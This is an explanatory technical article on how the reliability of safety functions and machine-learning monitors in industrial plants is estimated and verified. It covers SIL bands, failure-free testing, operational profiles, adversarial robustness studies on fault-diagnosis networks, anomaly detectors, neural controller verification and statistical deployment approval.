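A protective function, such as an alarm that stops an overheating pump, rarely has to act, and each occasion when it must is called a demand. Omron's *Does The Mode Of Operation Affect How The Safety Integrity Level Is Determined?* gives the required probability of failure on demand as the tolerable rate of hazardous events divided by the rate of demands. If a bearing begins to fail once in 10 years and the plant tolerates one undetected failure in 2,000 years, the alarm may fail on at most 10/2,000 = 0.005 of its demands.

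IEC 61508, the international standard for electronic safety systems, sorts these probabilities into four safety integrity levels (SILs). The bands in the table are for low-demand functions, which face at most one demand a year, according to the industrial sensor maker Pepperl+Fuchs. The last two columns give the number of demands a function must handle without failure to show, with 95 percent confidence, that its failure probability is below the upper or lower edge of its band.

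| Level | Probability of failure on demand | Demands for the upper edge | Demands for the lower edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 30 | 300 |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 300 | 3,000 |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 3,000 | 30,000 |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 30,000 | 300,000 |

The pump alarm needs SIL 2. The limit of 0.005 applies to the whole function, including the sensors and the switch that stops the motor, so the classifier's own failure rate must be lower.

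A failure rate depends on how often each fault causes a failure, so counting faults is not enough to determine it. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, cites a study by Adams of nine large IBM programs, in which about a third of the faults would each cause a failure only once in 5,000 years on average. Removing 100 such faults prevents 0.02 failures a year, while removing a single fault that causes a failure every five years prevents 0.2. Similarly, an attack may find thousands of counterexamples that silence the alarm, but they add little to the failure rate if the plant almost never produces those inputs.

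### Testing without a failure

If a function fails on a share p of its demands and the demands are independent, it handles n of them in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. A tester who wants to show that p is below 0.01 chooses n so that a function with p = 0.01 would pass only 5 percent of the time:

0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 = 298.1.

The test therefore needs 299 demands, or about 300, for p = 0.01, and 2,995, or about 3,000, for p = 0.001. Since ln 0.05 is almost −3, n is roughly 3/p for 95 percent confidence. For 99 percent confidence, it is roughly 4.6/p.

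*Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) matches these numbers to the upper edge of each band, so 300 demands are enough for SIL 2. Daniels and Tudor reproduce the standard's own guidance in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (2022). It uses the lower edge, which requires 3,000 demands. A maker who claims SIL 2 "by the statistics" should state which edge the test reached.

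A single pump with one demand every 10 years would take 3,000 years to supply 300 demands, so the tester has to use simulated failures, old records or data from many pumps. If the tester decides in advance to tolerate one failure, the number of demands required for p = 0.01 rises from 299 to 473.

### The operational profile

The operational profile is the probability distribution of the inputs a system receives in use. Suppose the plant sorts the pump's readings into three states and measures the monitor's error rate in each.

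| State | Share of readings | Error rate | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady running | 0.90 | 0.0001 | 0.00009 |
| Start-up | 0.09 | 0.002 | 0.00018 |
| Abnormal | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.00050 |
| All | 1.00 | | 0.00077 |

The monitor misclassifies 0.00077 of all readings, and almost two thirds of its errors come from the 1 percent of readings taken in abnormal states. If the pump ages and the abnormal share rises to 2 percent while steady running falls to 89 percent, the overall error rate rises by 65 percent to 0.0013, even though the monitor has not changed.

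The relevant figure is 0.05, which is only SIL 1, because the SIL bands used here apply to failures on demand and the demand is the abnormal state. Comparing 0.00077 with these bands would wrongly suggest SIL 3. With one demand in 10 years, the plant would have an undetected failure every 200 years instead of every 2,000. The errors in the other two states are false alarms. At one reading a minute, they would occur about every two and a half days, which may annoy operators enough to switch the monitor off.

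The figure of 0.05 also assumes that the monitor gets one reading per demand. If it gets three and its errors on them are independent, the probability that it misses the demand is 0.05³ = 0.000125. But if it misses the 5 percent of failures that neither heat nor shake the bearing, more readings don't help and the probability stays at 0.05.

### Adding up small cells

Three states are a crude division, because the error rate also varies within each state. In 2021 Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation and Operational Profiles*, proposed dividing the input space into many small cells instead. If Opᵢ is the probability that the next input falls in cell i, and λᵢ is the share of inputs in that cell that the classifier gets wrong, the overall misclassification probability is

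λ = Σ Opᵢ λᵢ.

The cells must be small enough for all inputs in a cell to have the same correct class. The researchers therefore measure the smallest distance between two records of different classes and make the cells slightly smaller than that. In their main example, which has two input variables, each between 0 and 1, the distance was 0.004013. They chose a cell width of 0.004, which gave 250 × 250 = 62,500 cells.

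They estimate Opᵢ by kernel density estimation, which places a small smooth hump on every record and adds the humps up. They then multiply the height of the sum at the centre of a cell by the cell's area to get the cell's probability. To find λᵢ, they draw random points from the cell and count how many the classifier gets wrong. λᵢ resembles the flip probability around a single input, except that it compares each answer with the correct class instead of the original prediction.

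A cell's correct class is the label of the records in it. If the records have different labels, the researchers set the cell's error rate to 1. If the cell is empty, they run the classifier on random points in it and treat the majority prediction as correct.

A certificate can replace the random points. Take a cell around (1.2, 1.7) that extends 0.1 in each direction, and suppose that every pump in it is failing. The original pump monitor has a score of 0.4 at the centre, so its certified L-infinity radius is 0.4/7 = 0.057, and the certified square covers 33 percent of the cell. If readings are spread evenly over the cell, the certificate bounds the error rate at 67 percent, while the true rate is 9 percent. The bound is this loose only near the boundary. Around (2, 3) the certificate covers the whole cell, and the error rate is zero. But with 52 sensors and the same ratio of radii, the certified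 cube near the boundary would cover less than a trillionth of its cell.

### Results and their uncertainty

Zhao and colleagues tested the model on three two-dimensional data sets and two sets of images.

| Data | Error on test data | Estimated λ | Upper bound, 97.5% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main example | 1.80% | 0.489% | 0.490% |
| Sparse records | 8.00% | 0.829% | 0.832% |
| Dense records | 0.79% | 0.525% | 0.525% |
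| MNIST digits | 2.35% | 3.65% | not given |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 8.53% | 23.4% | not given |

On the sparse data, the estimate is only about a tenth of the error on test data. Zhao and colleagues attribute such gaps to the robustness of the classifiers, but the vote in empty cells could also explain them. If the classifier is wrong throughout an empty cell, the wrong answer gets the most votes and is treated as correct, so the cell counts as free of errors. The gap is largest where records are sparse, as expected if the vote is the cause. In a plant, records are sparsest for abnormal states, so the model could miss the errors that matter most.

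The narrow upper bounds are also suspect. Zhao and colleagues calculate each product's variance from the variances of its two factors, add up the products' variances, and set the upper bound at 1.96 standard deviations above the estimate. For the main example they report a variance of 0.000004, which implies a standard deviation of 0.002 and an upper bound of 0.88 percent rather than the 0.49 percent they give. Either the reported variances are really standard deviations or the bounds are too low.

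The same calculation can be done for the pump. Suppose the error rate of 0.05 comes from 10 misses in 200 abnormal records, which gives it a standard error of 0.015. Suppose also that the abnormal share of 0.01 has a standard error of 0.002. Ignoring the other two states, the standard error of the overall rate is 0.00019. The 95 percent upper bound is 0.00077 + 1.645 × 0.00019 = 0.0011, so even the overall rate is not reliably below 0.001. The method treats all shares as independent, which cannot be strictly true because they add to 1.

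### Too many cells

The number of cells, like the number of balls needed to cover a plant's sensor readings, grows exponentially with the number of inputs. For images, Zhao and colleagues trained a network to compress each one to 8 or 16 numbers and divided that smaller space into cells. They examined only the most probable cells, 170,000 for the digits and 23,000 for the photographs. This takes about 20 hours for the digits, at 0.43 seconds per cell, and about 43 hours for the photographs, at 6.74 seconds per cell.

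They suggest examining enough cells to cover, say, 99 percent of the operational profile, and assigning the remaining cells either an error rate of 1 or the average of the examined ones. In the pump example, the missing 1 percent could be exactly the abnormal states. Assigning them an error rate of 1 gives an overall rate of 0.0103, which is too high to support a claim of any failure rate below 0.01. Using the average gives 0.00027, which omits the largest source of errors.

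Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021) developed the model further in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*. They randomly sample small regions around recorded inputs and average the regions' error rates, weighted by the operational profile. This makes the computation manageable and gives a variance for images too, although that variance leaves out the uncertainty in each region's weight and error rate.

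Dong and colleagues applied the method to a simulated underwater vehicle that recognises six objects, such as a pipe and an oil barrel, and to a real ground vehicle that reads five traffic signs. Training on attacked images lowered the estimated error rate for the underwater vehicle. For the ground vehicle, the same training reduced average precision, a measure of detection accuracy, from 0.98 to nearly 0.81. They warn that such a loss can outweigh the gain in robustness.

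*A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) uses ranges of probabilities instead of single values to represent doubts about the profile itself. For the pump, engineers might only know that the abnormal share lies between 0.005 and 0.03. If the share of steady running rises or falls to compensate, the overall error rate lies between 0.0005 and 0.0018, and a cautious assessor would use the higher figure.

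Zhao also warns against counting the same variation twice. If the recorded readings already contain sensor noise, the estimated profile does too, and adding noise again within each cell exaggerates its effect.

### What the numbers assume

Failure-free testing and the cell model both need a correct profile. Ladkin and Littlewood insist that the inputs in future use must have a distribution identical to that in the records, "not merely similar". They describe software with a maintenance mode that a particular combination of inputs switches on. The mode never appears in the records, but if the new plant occasionally produces that combination, the software stops performing its function. Testers cannot correct for a state they have never recorded, although they can correct for a known difference by testing abnormal states more often than they occur and then weighting the results by the true shares.

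The tests must also be independent. Suppose 3,000 abnormal readings come from 30 failing pumps, with 100 readings each. If the outcomes for readings from the same pump have a correlation of 0.5, a standard formula from survey statistics gives an effective number of

3,000 / (1 + 99 × 0.5) = 59.

With no misses, these readings support a failure probability below about 0.05, but not below 0.001. Memory in the software can also make the result of one test depend on earlier tests. Daniels and Tudor give the example of a counter that overflows after 65,535 successful runs and makes the next one fail.

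Accurate labels are the third requirement. If reviewers recognise only 80 percent of the monitor's failures, a failure-free test for p = 0.001 needs about 3,740 demands instead of 2,995. Some labels are also hard to obtain. When an operator stops a pump after an alarm, no one can observe whether it would have failed. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes the same problem in vehicles, where a safe outcome after braking does not prove that braking was necessary. Analysts there simulate what would have happened without the intervention, but the result depends on the simulation.

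Finally, the plant and the software must stay the same. Daniels and Tudor imagine a program that mishandles 29 February. If it started on 1 March 2016, it would run for 35,040 hours without failure and then fail on 29 February 2020. They say the count must restart after any change to the software unless someone can justify keeping the old data. If a monitor's maker retrains it every month, a test of 3,000 demands may never finish.

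### Whether software has a failure rate

Daniels and Tudor object to the whole approach. Software does not wear out, and a program that fails on an input will always fail on it, so they see no basis for treating its failures like those of a worn valve. The aviation software standard DO-178C likewise does not let engineers derive a failure rate from a program's assurance level.

The usual reply is that the randomness lies in the inputs. Nobody knows which reading will arrive next or exactly which readings the software gets wrong, so the next failure is uncertain even if the program is deterministic. Ladkin and Littlewood's *Software, the Urn Model, and Failure* adds that engineers have successfully used this view to assess protection software for British nuclear power plants. The reply is convincing for the pump monitor, because its readings are noisy and it keeps no memory between them. It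 is weaker for software that depends on its own past or on details of its surroundings that nobody has listed. The same paper reports a program that soon stopped working properly when assessors jammed the satellite navigation signal, although its developer had ruled out any dependence on it.

A more practical objection is that pure testing takes too long and makes no use of the assessor's other knowledge, including certificates. Bayesian methods can use such knowledge, but they normally require a complete prior distribution, meaning a probability for every possible failure rate before the test, and few assessors could justify one. Conservative Bayesian inference needs only a few of the assessor's beliefs and then uses the least favourable prior consistent with them.

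Suppose an assessor wants to be 95 percent confident that the pump monitor's overall error rate is below 0.001. Certificates and earlier tests have already made the assessor 90 percent confident that it is at most 0.0001. In the least favourable case, the rate is exactly 0.0001 with probability 0.9 and just above 0.001 otherwise. After n correct classifications, the assessor's confidence is

0.9 × 0.9999ⁿ / (0.9 × 0.9999ⁿ + 0.1 × 0.999ⁿ).

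An assessor who starts with 90 percent confidence reaches 95 percent after 830 classifications, compared with 2,995 in the ordinary test, which uses no prior belief. The reduction depends entirely on that starting confidence. An assessor who starts at 50 percent needs 3,270 classifications, more than the ordinary test requires.

Salako and Muhammad extend the method to classifiers with two kinds of error, false alarms and misses, and study what happens after a single error. The assessor then also needs to state the lowest the error rate could be, because an almost perfect classifier would hardly ever have made the error. If the pump monitor's error rate cannot be below 0.00001, the assessor needs about 5,400 classifications with one error to reach 95 percent.

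That number assumes the records do not show which kind of error occurred. If they show a miss, and the assessor believes that each kind of error has a rate of at least 0.000005, the number rises to about 6,700. If the assessor has a lower limit only for the total error rate, confidence drops to zero and stays there, because the prior may then include a good monitor that never misses, and the recorded miss rules that monitor out. Coarse records therefore make a monitor look better than detailed ones would, even with a method designed to be cautious. Salako and Muhammad also acknowledge that successive classifications are at best approximately independent, and they do not model wrong labels.

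*Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini, 2014) proposed an experiment to validate a related theory, which starts from the assessor's confidence that a program has no faults. This starting point may suit a short program with a complete specification. But a trained classifier almost certainly makes some errors, which is why Salako and Muhammad assume a lower limit above zero on the failure rate.

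### Passing a threshold by luck

Even if all the premises hold, an approval decision that compares an estimate with a fixed threshold depends partly on chance. Jiang and Yang (2026) study this for manufactured parts in *Finite-Sample Decision Instability in Threshold-Based Process Capability Approval*. Many buyers accept a supplier if its process capability index is at least 1.33. The index is the distance from the average part to the nearest tolerance limit, divided by three standard deviations. Inspectors estimate it from a sample, often 20 to 50 parts.

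If the true index is C and the threshold is C₀, the probability of passing with a sample of n parts is approximately

Φ(√n (C − C₀)/σ),

where σ is about 1 near the usual threshold. When C equals C₀, the result is Φ(0) = 0.5. A product whose true quality is exactly at the threshold therefore passes about half the time, and a larger sample does not change this. It only narrows the range around the threshold in which the decision is close to a coin toss. With 32 parts, inspectors make the wrong decision more than 30 percent of the time if the true index is within 0.05 of the threshold.

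Jiang and Yang also examined 880 dimensions of real parts, each measured 32 times. They repeatedly drew new samples from each set of measurements and checked whether the decision changed. It never changed for most dimensions, but it changed more than one time in five for 7.8 percent of them.

Suppose an assessor approves a monitoring classifier if it labels at least 95 percent of 400 test records correctly. A classifier whose true accuracy is exactly 95 percent passes 56 percent of the time. If it fails, its maker could ask for a test on a new sample.

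As a remedy, Jiang and Yang describe a safety margin that shrinks as the sample grows. With 32 parts, raising the threshold from 1.33 to 1.62 reduces a product's chance of acceptance from 50 to 5 percent if its true index is 1.33. However, a product with a true index of 1.62 now passes only half the time.

Failure-free testing has such a margin built in. A function that fails on 1 percent of demands has only a 5 percent chance of passing a test of 299 demands, but one that fails a tenth as often still has a 26 percent chance of failing the test. To pass with 95 percent probability, a function needs a failure probability of about 0.00017, almost 60 times lower than the 1 percent limit. The pump monitor, which misses 5 percent of demands, belongs in the SIL 1 band, but it has less than a one in four chance of completing the 29 failure-free demands needed to show this.

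## Tests on industrial monitoring and control tasks

The pump monitors in these calculations are invented, and most of the accuracies for real networks were measured on photographs and handwritten digits. Researchers have also attacked and verified networks for industrial tasks such as fault diagnosis, maintenance planning and process control, mostly in simulation.

### Attacks on fault diagnosis

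The usual test case is the Tennessee Eastman process, a fictitious chemical plant built around a reactor. A simulator produces the plant's sensor readings during normal operation and various faults, and a classifier has to identify the fault.

In *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Fault Detection and Diagnosis*, Pozdnyakov, Kovalenko and colleagues (2024) trained three networks on a version with 28 types of fault. Each network receives 1,664 values (52 signals at 32 successive times), standardised like the pump's readings. The first network has two ordinary layers. The second, a recurrent network, processes the values in order and retains information from earlier ones. The third, a convolutional network, detects patterns along the time axis.

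The table shows their accuracy when every value may change by up to ε. Random noise adds or subtracts ε with equal probability. The gradient attack is projected gradient descent. The black-box attacker sees only the network's inputs and outputs, trains a substitute network on them and attacks the substitute.

| Network | No attack | Random noise, ε = 0.03 | Random noise, 0.15 | Gradient attack, 0.03 | Gradient attack, 0.15 | Black-box attack, 0.03 | Black-box attack, 0.15 |
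|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-layer | 89% | 88% | 54% | 49% | 46% | 54% | 39% |
| Recurrent | 91% | 75% | 47% | 48% | 26% | 53% | 43% |
| Convolutional | 90% | 83% | 47% | 47% | 36% | 52% | 40% |

For the pump, an ε of 0.03 would correspond to changes of 0.15 °C and 0.015 mm/s. Both are below 1 percent of the average reading, and the smallest sensor bias Windmann and colleagues cite is 1.2 percent. An attacker who has never seen the network's weights can do almost as much damage with such changes as one who has.

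The gradient attack also missed some weaknesses. At 0.15, it reduced the two-layer network's accuracy to 46 percent, while the black-box attack reduced it to 39 percent. An attacker with full access could also have used the black-box method, so the 46 percent figure reflects a weak gradient attack, possibly because of masked gradients.

More surprisingly, random noise of 0.15 reduced every network's accuracy by more than a third, even though with 1,664 values it should do far less damage than a worst-case change of the same size. The simulated data may partly explain this. *Batch Distillation Data for Developing Machine Learning Anomaly Detection Methods* (2025) describes the Tennessee Eastman data as essentially deterministic, with some added noise. A network trained on such data can rely on fine details that a real sensor's noise would hide.

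Pozdnyakov and colleagues then tried several defences. The next table shows the convolutional network at ε = 0.15.

| Defence | No attack | Random noise | Gradient attack | Black-box attack | Carlini and Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 47% | 36% | 40% | 31% |
| Training on attacked data | 77% | 76% | 75% | 76% | 75% |
| Autoencoder that cleans the input | 77% | 74% | 73% | 66% | 70% |
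| Rounding to 32 levels | 82% | 57% | 42% | 44% | 77% |
| Defensive distillation | not given | 47% | 81% | 32% | 32% |
| Attacked data and 256 levels | 89% | 78% | 48% | 74% | 81% |

Each entry in the table is an upper bound on the network's robust accuracy, so the lowest figure in each row is the most informative. Judged by its lowest figure, defensive distillation is useless, although a tester who tried only the gradient attack would have rated it best. Training on attacked data protects most evenly across the attacks but lowers ordinary accuracy by 13 percentage points. The last defence in the table keeps almost all of the ordinary accuracy and withstands every attack tested except the gradient attack.

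None of these defences provides a robustness certificate. The study reports only overall accuracy, so it doesn't show how many errors were missed faults rather than false alarms or mix-ups between faults.

### Whether the altered readings could occur

Pozdnyakov and colleagues limit the size of each change but don't check whether the altered readings are physically possible. Each of the 1,664 values can change independently, so the level in a tank may jump up and down between samples while its inflow and outflow stay constant. An attacker on the plant's data network can send such readings, but a consistency check might expose them.

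*Adversarial Vulnerabilities in Neural Operator Digital Twins* (2026) sets stricter limits on the altered inputs. It attacks a network that replaces a slower simulation of heat and coolant flow in nuclear systems, and it keeps the altered inputs within the design limits. Velocities, for example, stay between 4.25 and 4.77 m/s, while the design allows 4.0 to 5.0 m/s. Checking each range separately rules out absurd values but can still allow impossible combinations. Two meters on the same pipe could read 4.3 and 4.7 m/s, each of which is acceptable by itself.

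In *One-Variable Attack on The Industrial Fault Classification System and Its Defense*, Zhuo, Shardt and Ge (2022) test a black-box attack that changes only one variable. The attack chooses the variable so that the altered sample also looks normal in the two-dimensional plots that people use to inspect such data. Compared with a leading gradient attack that changes every variable, it succeeded almost as often on the Tennessee Eastman process and more often on data about steel plate defects. This matters for safety as well as security because one faulty sensor can also change a single variable, although a random fault would be less likely than an attacker to hit the critical one.

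### From the simulator to a real plant

An anomaly detector could provide a second line of defence. It learns what normal operation looks like and flags readings that depart from it. *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget* (Blakely, 2026) tested 11 detectors on the Tennessee Eastman simulator and on data from a real liquid-sodium test loop.

Blakely inserted disturbances into recordings of normal operation, scaling each one to the range of the affected signal to make them comparable. At the second of four severity levels, the altered values stay inside that range but have a standard deviation of about a sixth of its width. For one simulator signal, this is 3.3 times the normal standard deviation. These changes are much larger than the 0.03 to 0.15 standard deviations used in the attacks on fault classifiers, so the results don't show whether the detectors would flag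 changes that small.

Every detector had to keep false alarms to at most 0.1 percent of normal samples. With a sample every 30 seconds, a detector makes 2,880 decisions a day, so this limit allows about three false alarms daily. The table shows the share of disturbed samples flagged by the best detector in each of two families. The classical family includes principal component analysis, which learns how the signals normally vary together. The neural family consists of an autoencoder and a forecasting network.

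| Disturbance | Classical, simulator | Classical, real loop | Neural, simulator | Neural, real loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oscillating flow | 1.00 | 0.06 | 0.34 | 0.01 |
| Small setpoint changes, as an operator might make | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.12 |
| Unstable control loop | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.01 |
| Linked signals moved together | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.41 | 0.02 |
| Gradual loss of sensor precision | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.00 |
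| Replay of earlier readings | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Sensor drift with dropouts | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

The neural detectors did far worse on the real loop, while the best classical detectors did worse on only one disturbance. The comparison slightly favours the classical family, because its best results come from four detectors and the neural family has only two. The low detection rates also exaggerate the problem, because a detector that flags 10 percent of samples would raise about 12 alarms during an hour of drift, and an operator would probably notice them.

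No detector family caught the replay. The replayed readings were recorded during normal operation, so they look normal even if the plant is failing. A robustness certificate would not help either, because the monitor would correctly classify the old readings as normal.

One classical detector scores how fast the signals change, so engineers could have predicted its failures. A constant offset doesn't change the differences between samples, and the detector did no better than chance on an offset in the real loop. It did worse than chance when sensors froze, because a frozen signal changes less than a healthy one. Principal component analysis, which uses the signal levels, separated the frozen sensors perfectly from normal operation. A plant that runs several detectors should therefore choose ones that measure different things.

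The two processes differ in more ways than one being real and the other simulated, so the drop can't be attributed to simulation alone. Blakely's method also leaves out the plant's reaction. When the program changes a recorded valve command, the controller doesn't respond and the temperature doesn't change. The loop ran steadily for almost the whole recording, with no start-ups or shutdowns, and the disturbances did not adapt to the detectors. Blakely acknowledges that neural networks might do better in a plant that often changes its operating state.

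Other work supports the finding, however. According to Blakely, *Beyond Tennessee Eastman* (2026) compared 30 detection methods on the simulator and two pilot plants, and found much lower scores on the real data than researchers usually publish for the simulator. Real data with real anomalies are also becoming easier to obtain. *NoBOOM* is a collection of labelled data from chemical processes, including one running at the company BASF.

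### Networks that predict a number

Many industrial networks predict a number rather than a class. For example, the Collins Aerospace networks in the verification competition estimate remaining life, so a verifier has to prove that the estimate stays within set limits instead of proving that the predicted class doesn't change.

Suppose a network for the pump estimates the remaining life in hours as

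R = 800 − 50a − 100b.

For readings of (2, 3), the estimated remaining bearing life is 400 hours. If each reading may be wrong by up to 0.5, the estimate stays between 325 and 475 hours. There is a decision boundary only when someone uses the estimate to make a decision. If the plant replaces bearings with less than 300 hours left, these errors cannot change the decision, but with a threshold of 350 hours they can.

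Ladner and colleagues describe 62 instances of three kinds of property for the Collins networks. The robustness checks limit how far the estimate may move when a few inputs change. The monotonicity checks shift readings in one direction by 5 to 20 percent and require the estimate to move in the expected direction. The if-then checks require the estimate to lie in a stated range when the inputs are within given ranges.

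The three can disagree. Suppose the pump's network had few records of strong vibration and learned

R = 600 − 100b + 150 ReLU(b − 3).

The estimated bearing life falls from 400 hours at b = 2 to 300 at b = 3, then rises to 400 at b = 5. A robustness check that allows a change of 150 hours from the estimate at b = 3 passes over this whole range. A monotonicity check fails because the estimate rises after b = 3, and stronger vibration should never lengthen a bearing's life. An if-then check that requires at most 350 hours whenever b is 3 or more also fails, since the estimate is 400 at b = 5. The monotonicity and if-then checks are probably more useful to a maintenance engineer than the robustness check, because they test whether the estimate makes sense.

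The Collins monotonicity checks start from a recorded reading. Proving monotonicity for every pair of readings requires analyzing two runs of the network at once, which the competition's old specification language could not express. The 2026 competition introduced a new version of the language and included 50 monotonicity checks on the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks.

Power grid operators have to find generator settings that meet demand without overloading a line. Calculating the solution is slow, so some researchers train neural networks to predict it, but a prediction may slightly break physical or technical limits. In the competition's grid benchmark, a second part of the network calculates the size of any violation, and the verifier must prove that it stays below a tolerance for all loads in a given range. The benchmark covers power balance at each node, line and generator limits,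 and voltage.

For example, suppose a node has a load of L megawatts. The network sets the local generator to 0.6L and predicts that the lines will bring in 0.39L, which leaves 0.01L missing. If the load can vary between 95 and 105 megawatts, the worst violation is 1.05 megawatts, so a tolerance of 2 megawatts can be proved. In a real grid, supply has to match load, so the flows would differ from the prediction. The proof bounds the plan's error, but an engineer still has to work out whether the equipment can absorb the difference.

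The benchmark's designers chose the load ranges and tolerances so that a simple gradient attack found no counterexample. They also note that the changes in load don't exactly match physical laws. A proof on this benchmark therefore tests the verifier more than the network's fitness to run a grid.

### Controllers in closed loop

A controller's output changes the plant's state, which changes the controller's next input. The important property is how the plant's state changes over time, which a certificate for a single output does not establish.

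Suppose a network controls the level in a tank. Let x be the deviation from the target, with a safe range from −1 to 1. Every minute the network reads x and changes the level by −0.5x, so the next deviation is 0.5x. Any deviation in the safe range moves to between −0.5 and 0.5, which is also safe. The same argument applies to every following minute, so a proof about one step covers operation of any length. The competition's benchmark of safe states for control tasks requires this kind of proof.

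If the sensor reading is wrong by e, the next deviation is 0.5x − 0.5e. For errors of up to 1, a deviation that starts between −1 and 1 always stays in that range, so the tank remains safe. With a constant error of 0.1, the deviation settles at −0.1.

A sensor stuck at 0.1 is far more dangerous, although each command still looks harmless. The controller lowers the level by 0.05 every minute, so a tank that starts on target reaches the limit after 20 minutes. The proof does not cover this fault because the sensor's error grows as the level falls and exceeds 1 once the deviation falls below −0.9.

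A stronger property is that the plant returns to its target. Engineers prove this with a Lyapunov function, which is zero at the target and positive elsewhere, and which falls at every step. For the tank without sensor errors, x² works because each step reduces it to a quarter of its previous value. In another competition benchmark, verifiers must prove such a decrease for a small four-rotor drone. Its 80 instances cover randomly chosen rings around the target, so solving them does not necessarily prove stability for the whole region.

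In the drone benchmark, a small neural network trained to imitate the drone's motion replaces the real equations. This makes the proof easier because the whole loop then consists of ReLUs, but the guarantee applies only to the imitated motion. Engineers can account for a worn valve by giving the verifier a range for the valve's effect instead of a single value. If the tank's valve has k times its modelled effect, the next deviation is (1 − 0.5k)x, which is still smaller in size than the current deviation x for any k between 0 and 4.

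Control systems that use a camera are harder to verify. A benchmark for a taxiing aircraft replaces the camera with a network that generates images from the aircraft's position, its heading and two numbers that describe the surroundings. The verifier proves that the steering command stays close to a simple linear formula, which engineers can use to analyse the aircraft's path. Here too, engineers have to trust the image generator.

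### Deciding whether to deploy a controller

If a full proof is not feasible, engineers can test a controller in simulation and use statistics to decide whether to approve it. *DEPLOY-RL* (Jang, Baek and colleagues, 2026) proposes such a procedure for controllers trained by trial and error (reinforcement learning). The procedure approves the controller, rejects it or abstains. If it abstains, the plant uses a conventional controller.

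The boundary in this method lies between operating conditions. A condition x might be a combination of sensor noise, delay and drift. For each condition, a simulation gives the controller a score

f(x) = 1 − (0.5v + 0.3c + 0.2t),

where v is the rate at which it violates the plant's limits, c measures how bad the worst 5 percent of outcomes are, and t is the recovery time as a share of the simulated period. The controller fails if the score is below 0.8. With v = 0.1, c = 0.3 and t = 0.2, the score is 0.82, so a controller can violate its limits 10 percent of the time and still pass.

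Simulations are expensive, so the method chooses each new condition carefully. A statistical model predicts the score μ(x) and its uncertainty σ(x) for conditions that nobody has simulated yet. The next simulation uses the condition with the highest value of

−|μ(x) − 0.8| + 2σ(x) + γw(x).

The first term favours conditions near the boundary and the second favours unfamiliar ones. The weight w(x) is high for conditions that are likely in operation according to a "deployment contract", a description of the expected conditions. During the search, γ rises from 0.5 towards 2.

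After scaling, the first term can vary by at most about 1 and the second by 2, but the third can reach 10. The search may therefore select a likely condition well inside the safe region over an unlikely one at its edge. The weighting still seems to help, because the share of approved controllers that failed rose from 4.4 to 8.2 percent when it was removed.

### What the conformal bound guarantees

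A neural network called the certifier turns the results of the search into a predicted risk p̂ between 0 and 1. To find out how far to trust it, Jang and colleagues use conformal risk control, which sets a safety margin from the errors on earlier cases. They take 500 other controllers and test each one in new conditions drawn from the contract. A controller counts as unsafe (y = 1) if it fails in more than 5 percent of them, and as safe (y = 0) otherwise. Its error score is

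s = max(0, y − p̂),

which is positive only if the certifier underestimated the risk. The margin q is the 451st smallest of the 500 scores. The procedure approves a new controller if p̂ + q is at most 0.05, rejects it if p̂ alone is above 0.05, and abstains in between.

If the new controller is comparable to the other 500, its score is equally likely to take any rank among the 501, so the chance that it exceeds q is at most 50/501, or just under 10 percent. An unsafe controller that gets approved has a p̂ of at most 0.05, so its score s is at least 0.95, which exceeds q because q is at most 0.05. The probability that a controller is both unsafe and approved is therefore at most 10 percent.

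This guarantee does not limit the share of approved controllers that are unsafe. If the procedure approved only 100 of every 1,000 controllers, all 100 could be unsafe without breaking the bound. If fewer than 10 percent of all controllers were unsafe, approving every controller would also satisfy the bound.

Suppose instead that 100 of the 500 test controllers are unsafe. The 400 safe ones have a score of 0, so q is the 51st smallest score among the unsafe ones. The procedure can approve a controller only if q is at most 0.05, so the certifier must have given at least 51 unsafe controllers a predicted risk of 0.95 or more. The other 49 could have a predicted risk of zero and pass. That is 9.8 percent of the 500, almost exactly what the bound allows.

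The guarantee depends on several assumptions:

- The new controller and the 500 others must be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. A plant that trains 20 controllers and submits the best one breaks this assumption. Jang and colleagues produced their own set from 18 training configurations with 28 random seeds each, and call it a practical approximation.
- The conditions used to label the controllers must be separate from those used in the search, which deliberately looks for trouble.
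- The certifier must stay fixed, and its training must not have involved any of these controllers.
- The contract must describe the conditions that the plant will really meet.

The result is an average over controllers and over possible sets of 500, so it does not give the probability that one particular approved controller is unsafe.

The standard for the label "safe" is also lenient. Each test in the papermaking simulation lasts eight hours, so a controller that fails 5 percent of them would fail about once a week in continuous operation, if conditions matched the contract. The labels are also uncertain, because with 500 test conditions, a controller that really fails 6 percent of the time would still be labeled safe about one time in five.

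### Simulated results

Jang and colleagues tested the method on a simulated paper mill, which they had checked against production data, and on the Tennessee Eastman process. On average, 4.4 percent of the approved controllers were unsafe, with 3.7 percent for papermaking and 5.1 percent for Tennessee Eastman. Coverage is the share of controllers that received a clear decision, either approval or rejection. "Straddle" is an older method that searches for the boundary without regard to the contract, and a deep ensemble compares the predictions of several networks.

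| Method | Unsafe share of approved controllers | Coverage | Unsafe share at 85% coverage | Simulations in the search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DEPLOY-RL | 4.4% | 88.6% | 4.8% | 152 |
| Straddle | not given | not given | 7.2% | 185 |
| Deep ensemble | 8.6% | 79.8% | 8.2% | 320 |

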